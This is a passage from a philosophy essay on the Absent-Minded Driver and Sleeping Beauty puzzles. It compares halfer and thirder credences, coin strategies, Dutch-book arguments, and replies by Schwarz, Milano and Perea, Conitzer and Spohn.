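| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.743 | 1.49 | 1.32 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.51 | 1.44 |

A halfer who expects to toss the 2/3 coin would rather continue. If the coin's probability of landing on "continue" is about 0.743, she is indifferent between leaving and continuing, as the thirder is at 2/3, but she values tossing the coin less than leaving or continuing.

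The reason is the factor *b*/(2 − *b*). At the first exit, where she wants to go on, she thinks a 2/3 coin has only a 1/2 chance of sending her on. At the second exit, where she wants to leave, she thinks it has its ordinary 1/3 chance of making her leave. So tossing the coin gives her less of the benefit of continuing and no extra benefit from leaving. With *c* = 2/3, the average value of continuing and leaving, weighted 2/3 to 1/3, is 1.56, but the toss is worth only 1.33.

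Her expected payoff is a convex function of *b*, which means its graph curves upwards and its highest point is always at one end. So whatever she expects of herself, her best option is to leave outright or to continue outright. Neither is ratifiable, because if she expects to leave, continuing is worth 4 and leaving 0, and if she expects to continue, leaving is worth 2 and continuing 1.

Schwarz makes the same point in the 2008 post with a payoff of 1 for home and 0 for the other outcomes. A halfer who expects to toss a fair coin values the toss at 1/4. The post gives the value of continuing as 1/2, but the correct value is 3/8. The post mistakenly includes 1/8 for the chance of leaving at the second exit, and a driver who continues outright cannot leave there. Continuing is still better than tossing, so Schwarz is still right that a halfer who has decided to toss a coin would prefer not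 to toss it.

All of this depends on using the halfer's credence for the present toss. A causal theorist might object that a coin's effects depend on its chance, even if the driver's credence in the result differs from it. If the driver replaces *b*/(2 − *b*) with *b*, her expected payoff becomes a straight line, which is flat at *c* ≈ 0.743. A coin with that bias would then be ratifiable, although she would not choose it at the bar. Schwarz says in the abstract of the 2015 article that causal halfing has a different solution from the other three combinations. Persistent instability and the 0.743 coin would both fit this description.

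According to the abstract, the paper also offers a lesson about how to interpret mixed strategies, which involve chance. Piccione and Rubinstein had already distinguished a "mixed" strategy, a single toss before the trip, from a "behavioral" one, a fresh toss at each exit. The 2008 post suggests another distinction, between tossing a coin and being undecided. The causal thirder can be equally content being 2/3 confident that she will continue or tossing a coin that gives her a 2/3 chance of continuing.

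At least on the 2008 treatment, a halfer can be stably undecided between continuing and leaving, but she cannot stably decide to let a coin with the same probabilities choose for her. If she expects to do the same thing at both exits and is 4/5 confident that she will continue, both plain acts are worth 1.6 to her, so she has no reason to change her mind. By the method of the post, a coin with a 4/5 chance of sending her on is worth only 1.44.

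## What divides the answers, and the later replies

### Is reaching an exit news?

The driver's best choice at an exit depends partly on what she learns by reaching it. Piccione and Rubinstein's puzzle relies on the assumption that she learns nothing, because a change of plan is not puzzling if new information explains it.

According to Milano and Perea's *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2024), Rabinowicz holds in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* that the driver's circumstances change between the bar and an exit because she may no longer be able to carry out her whole strategy. A strategy specifies what to do at both exits, and by the time she is at an exit she may already have made one of those choices. That would explain why she values the 2/3 coin at 4/3 at the bar and 8/5 at an exit, but it gives her no reason to toss a different coin. Similarly, Aumann, Hart and Perry hold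 in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ without conflicting.

Milano and Perea go further and hold that she gets new evidence. They divide the trip into two periods. In the first, the driver reaches the first exit. In the second, she is either at the second exit or already on the road into the disastrous area. Combining the three destinations with the two periods gives six possibilities, and Milano and Perea split the planning probability of each destination evenly between the periods. When the driver sees an exit, she can rule out being in the second period of a trip to the disastrous area. She drops that possibility and rescales the others, which is ordinary conditioning. For a driver with a 2/3 coin, the figures are these:

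| Destination | Period | Before she sees an exit | After she sees an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motel | First | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | Second | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Home | First | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Home | Second | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Disastrous area | First | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| Disastrous area | Second | 1/6 | 0 |

Her credence that this is the first exit comes to 3/5, and her credence that the trip ends in the disastrous area falls from 1/3 to 1/5. These are the thirder's figures. Milano and Perea then look for the coin that is best if she uses it at both exits, and get 0.53, as Schwarz does for the evidential thirder. They say their reasoning differs from his and does not require accepting evidential decision theory.

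The weak point is the column of starting probabilities. At the bar, the driver is certain that she is in neither period, so she never had a credence of 1/6 in being on the disastrous road. Someone who finds herself at a random moment of the trip would have that credence. Milano and Perea suggest imagining that nature picks the period at random, and they acknowledge that other assumptions lead back to 2/3. If the first period gets the whole probability of a disastrous trip, the driver has nothing to rule out, and the answer is 2/3. She also gets 2/3 if she moves the excluded 1/6 to the most similar remaining possibility, being at the first exit and about to leave. So their model can represent a halfer as well as a thirder. They choose between the two with a theorem about Dutch strategies.

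Even when the driver learns something new, her preferred plan need not change. In another model, Milano and Perea suppose that she may fail to notice an exit and drive past it. Suppose she misses neither exit with probability 0.3, only the first with probability 0.3, only the second with probability 0.2, and both with probability 0.2. If she plans to leave at any exit she notices, she gets home when she misses only the first and reaches the motel when she misses both, so the plan is worth 1.4. Continuing is worth 1. Once she sees an exit, she knows that she does not miss both, and leaving is now worth 1.5. Her preference cannot reverse, because both plans lead to the motel in the case she has ruled out. This driver differs from Piccione and Rubinstein's, who notices every exit and then forgets it.

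In the model with six possibilities, what she rules out does affect her choice. Its probability is (1 − *b*)/2, so the coins most likely to take her into the disastrous area gain most when she rules it out.

Milano and Perea accept that the driver will plan on 2/3 and then choose 0.53. They also deny that she can rationally commit herself to either number in advance. She would regret 2/3 at an exit, and at the bar she judges 0.53 to be worse. Ulysses had a reason to tie himself to the mast because he expected the sirens to make him irrational, but the driver expects to update her beliefs correctly.

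Normally, a person who expects to be rational and better informed later should defer to her later credences. Milano and Perea argue that this rule, the principle of Reflection, does not apply to the driver. She is certain to reach the first exit, but when she does, she will not know which exit it is.

If that is right, it is unclear why the prospect of regret should stop her from committing. A device that locked in the 2/3 coin would raise her expected payoff from about 1.28 to 1.33, and at the bar she has no reason to adopt the valuations that would later make her regret it. Milano and Perea themselves say that a driver who must choose in advance and cannot change her mind should choose 2/3, and it is hard to see why she may not make the same commitment voluntarily.

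### One exit or both

The step from the thirder's credences to 0.53 requires the driver to treat her choice at one exit as her choice at both. Milano and Perea defend this against an approach by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who replaces the driver with two players. A random draw determines which of them acts at the first exit, and each takes the other's choice as fixed. Gilboa's symmetric equilibria coincide with Aumann, Hart and Perry's solution. Milano and Perea object that the two players are the same person at different times, so if one reasoned her way to a different choice, the other probably would too.

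They do not apply this thought to bets. In their theorem, a bookmaker offers the driver one bet at the bar and another at every exit, both on whether she gets past the first exit. Let *p* be her credence that she will, before the trip, and *q* her credence when she is at an exit. If both lie strictly between 0 and 1, she is safe from every Dutch strategy of this form exactly when

*q*/(1 − *q*) = 2*p*/(1 − *p*).

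This is equivalent to *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*), the thirder's credence.

To see why, suppose the bet at an exit brings her *x* if she gets past the first exit and *y* if she does not. She accepts it if *qx* + (1 − *q*)*y* is positive. Under the theorem's condition, this happens exactly when 2*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* is positive. That second sum is the gain someone at the bar would expect from taking the bet at every exit, with *x* counted twice because a trip that passes the first exit includes two offers. So she accepts only bets with a positive expected gain at the bar, and such bets cannot add up to a guaranteed loss.

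A halfer has *q* = *p*, which violates the condition. With a 2/3 coin, these bets exploit her:

| | She gets past the first exit | She leaves at the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Bet at the bar | +18 | −26 |
| Bet at each exit | −10, twice | +24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

At the bar, the first bet is worth about 3.33 to her. At an exit, the second is worth (2/3)(−10) + (1/3)(24), or about 1.33. She accepts both and loses 2 however the coin lands.

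This calculation counts the second bet once. Milano and Perea justify this by noting that the driver has no immediate control over whether she bets at the other exit. But she has no immediate control over her coin there either, and they let the coin vary with her present choice. If the halfer treats bets the way Milano and Perea treat coins, she expects to lose 20, rather than 10, if she gets past the first exit. The bet is then worth about −5.33 and she declines it. In general, she accepts only if 2*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* is positive, so she is safe from every Dutch strategy of this form.

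A thirder who counts both bets can still be led into a sure loss. Suppose a bet offered at the bar loses her 22 if she gets past the first exit and wins her 68 if she does not. A bet offered at each exit she reaches wins her 10 if she gets past the first exit and loses her 70 if she does not. At the bar, she values the bet there at 8. At an exit, her credence that she gets past the first exit is 4/5, and in that case she wins 10 twice, so she values betting at (4/5)(20) − (1/5)(70) = 2. She therefore takes every bet and loses 2 whether or not she gets past the first exit.

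As in Briggs's proof for Sleeping Beauty, the driver is safe from these losses if she is a thirder who considers one exit at a time, or a halfer who considers both together. Either combination leads her to the 2/3 coin. She gets 0.53 only if she combines the thirder's credences with considering both exits together, which the theorem doesn't support. Milano and Perea might reply that the continuation probability is a single quantity, which the driver fixes when she reaches an exit. They leave its interpretation open at first, and thank Schwarz for raising the issue. But if she is at the second exit, she can't now choose which coin she tossed at the first, just as she can't undo a bet she made there.

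Each of the two safe methods is vulnerable to some kind of bet. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, describes a trap for thirders in which the payoff depends on two choices together. On Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that wins her $8 on heads and loses her $7 on tails. Each time she wakes, she may say "deal". If the coin landed heads and she says it, she loses $9. If it landed tails and she says it on both days, she wins $6 in total.

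A causal thirder says "deal" if she is at least 3/4 confident that, given tails, she also says it on the other day. If she is certain of this, she expects to gain (2/3)(6) − (1/3)(9) = $1, but she loses $1 however the coin landed. She could also settle on refusing, because if she expects to refuse on the other day, saying "deal" now can only cost her money. A halfer always refuses. Milano and Perea's theorem concerns bets that pay separately at each exit, so it does not cover this case.

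Evidential halfers are trapped by a different set of bets, which Conitzer devised using white, black and grey rooms. According to Conitzer, Beauty goes wrong by counting a biased selection of cases. In a white room, she also counts the bets she would accept in black rooms. Those bets lose money in only one case, when a black room on Monday is followed by a grey one on Tuesday. The white walls rule that case out, so she counts only the profitable bets in black rooms.

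Briggs's proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer uses an analogy to defend the assumption that Beauty's choice is also evidence about what she does with different but symmetric information. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference. The bets still work even if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in a room of the other colour.

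The same difficulty can arise on the motorway. Suppose a fair coin toss decided which exit has a red sign and which has a blue one, and the driver now sees a red sign. On the usual form of halfing, she rules out the trips on which she never sees a red sign and keeps the prior probabilities of the rest. Three kinds of trip remain: she leaves at a red first exit, with weight (1 − *b*)/2; she continues past a red first exit, with weight *b*/2; or she continues past a blue first exit, also with weight *b*/2.

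Her credence that she gets past the first exit is now 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is the thirder's credence. If she also takes her choice at the red sign as evidence of her choice at the blue one, her best coin is 0.53 rather than 2/3, even though the colour doesn't help her find her way. Conitzer discusses another form of halfing, prompted by an objection from John Pittard, which treats the present moment as a random draw from the moments in the experiment. It would keep the driver's best coin at 2/3, but it does not protect Beauty from the bets in coloured rooms. Conitzer concludes that the fault there lies with evidential decision theory rather than with halfing.

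### Credence and chance

When halfers and thirders disagree about getting past the first exit, they are also disagreeing about how credence should follow known chance. The figures in brackets are for a 2/3 coin.

| What she is considering | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence |
|---|---|---|
| The toss at the first exit comes up "continue" | *b* (0.67) | 2*b*/(1 + *b*) (0.80) |
| The same, given that she is at the first exit | *b*/(2 − *b*) (0.50) | *b* (0.67) |
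| The present toss comes up "continue" | *b*(1 + *b*)/2 (0.56) | *b* (0.67) |

Nobody's credence can equal the chance in both the first row and the last. If the present toss comes up "continue", so does the toss at the first exit, because the present toss either is that toss or happens only if she continued there. The reverse is not true, since she may be at the second exit and about to leave. Schwarz describes this as an apparent counterexample to the Principal Principle, the rule that credence should equal known chance. He refers to the 2015 article for the calculations, and his abstract lists the connection between credence and chance among its general lessons.

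The Principal Principle has always had an exception for people with information about the result, such as someone who has seen the coin land. Milano and Perea mention a reviewer's suggestion that the driver may be such a person. Her being at the second exit shows how the first toss came out, but she cannot tell whether she is there. *Chance Deference De Se* addresses the same kind of case and proposes a more general form of the rule for people who have lost track of the time, with surprising consequences for Sleeping Beauty.

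The halfer's mismatch is harder to accept when someone tells her where she is. If her coin is fair and she learns that she is at the first exit, she should be 2/3 confident that it will come up "leave", although she has not tossed it yet. Conitzer notes that Kai Draper and Joel Pust built a Dutch book on this reaction, which is easy to adapt to the driver. At the bar she buys a bet that costs 15 and pays 31 if the first toss comes up "continue". At the first exit, after the announcement, she buys one that costs 19 and pays 31 if it comes up "leave". She expects to profit from each bet when she buys it, but she pays 34 in total and gets back 31 however the coin lands. Changing her decision theory does not help, because the bookmaker offers each bet only once. She could avoid the loss by keeping her credence at 1/2 after the announcement, as double halfers do, but then she would not be conditioning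 in the ordinary way.

The choice also affects what the driver can learn about an unfamiliar coin. A halfer who supposes that the coin is fair thinks "continue" less likely than "leave" on the present toss. If it comes up "continue", she should treat that as stronger evidence against fairness than "leave" would have been. Schwarz finds this strange at first but is inclined to accept it. If the present toss comes up "continue", then the first toss did, and it is more likely that a second did too, so the result is information about two tosses. Thirders also get a strange result. They already expect the first toss to come up "continue" with credence 2/3, so if they learn that it did, they should treat that as better support for fairness than "leave" would have been.

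In the same post, Schwarz calls himself "a halfer about degrees of belief, but a thirder about objective support". On that view, the evidence at an exit can support one credence while the driver ought to have another.

### Beliefs that have to serve twice

In his 2025 paper, Schwarz explains how the two could differ. He asks how Beauty should prepare on Sunday for the beliefs she will wake up with, and judges the options by their expected accuracy, or how close to the truth the beliefs can be expected to be. Someone sure of keeping track of time should wake up certain that it is Monday, but Beauty should not, because if the coin lands tails, she will wake up with the same beliefs on Tuesday and be badly wrong.

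After tails, Beauty has to have the same credences at both wakings. Schwarz averages the accuracy of those credences over the two wakings, so heads and tails still count equally. The waking after heads gets weight 1/2, and the two after tails get 1/4 each. Beauty does best to match her credences to these weights, which makes her a halfer. If she instead added the two scores for tails, all three wakings would have the same weight and she would be a thirder.

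To defend averaging, Schwarz imagines Fred, who lives on a planet with two moons. While Fred sleeps, a machine will destroy his body and recreate it on one moon or on both, depending on a fair coin. Adding would make Fred wake up 2/3 confident that there are two of him, though he has learned nothing unexpected. It would also make anyone undecided about a version of quantum mechanics in which people constantly split grow more confident in it just by waiting. Schwarz thinks this is clearly wrong. A thirder can reply that Fred's waking up is evidence, but then she has to accept the conclusion about quantum mechanics or explain why that case is different.

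Schwarz agrees with thirders about Beauty's evidence. Because she is awake, she can rule out heads and Tuesday together, which leaves three equally probable cases. Milano and Perea's driver reasons similarly when she rules out being on the disastrous road. Schwarz can therefore accept that their update describes what the driver's evidence supports and still deny that it determines what she should believe.

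He makes a similar reply to a well-known argument for thirding. The argument imagines that Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, and that soon after waking on Tuesday she gets a signal if the coin landed heads. When no signal comes, her credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and her evidence is then the same as in the original story. Schwarz accepts all this but points out that in the new story she has to rely on her beliefs twice however the coin lands. That difference can justify different credences if earlier beliefs constrain later ones, but if only present evidence matters, it can't, and the thirder is right.

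He concedes that a bookmaker can exploit a halfer who follows causal decision theory. He thinks this shows only that Beauty falls short of an ideal that the experiment prevents her from meeting. This reply weakens Dutch book arguments against halfers, but it equally weakens the ones he uses against thirders.

In *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness* (2025), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that the puzzle is about indexical beliefs, which one would express with words such as "here" or "now", and about alternatives that the driver cannot tell apart. He denies that forgetting is the central issue. He identifies an assumption about how indexical beliefs relate to other beliefs, states it as a general symmetry principle that holds before any evidence, and argues that it entails the favoured solution, but he offers no new solution himself.

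Halfers and thirders agree that, on a trip that passes both exits, the driver is equally likely to be at either. They disagree about how to weigh such a trip against one that ends at the first exit, so a symmetry principle can decide between them only if it also covers that comparison.

Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, disagrees with Spohn and says that the possible memory loss is what makes Beauty's problem non-trivial. But Schwarz's own example provides some of the best evidence for Spohn's claim, because Fred forgets nothing. Conitzer also has a version of the coloured rooms in which two people share a bank account and neither loses any memories. For both Fred and Beauty, one set of beliefs may have to serve in two places. Forgetting can cause this, as it does for the driver.
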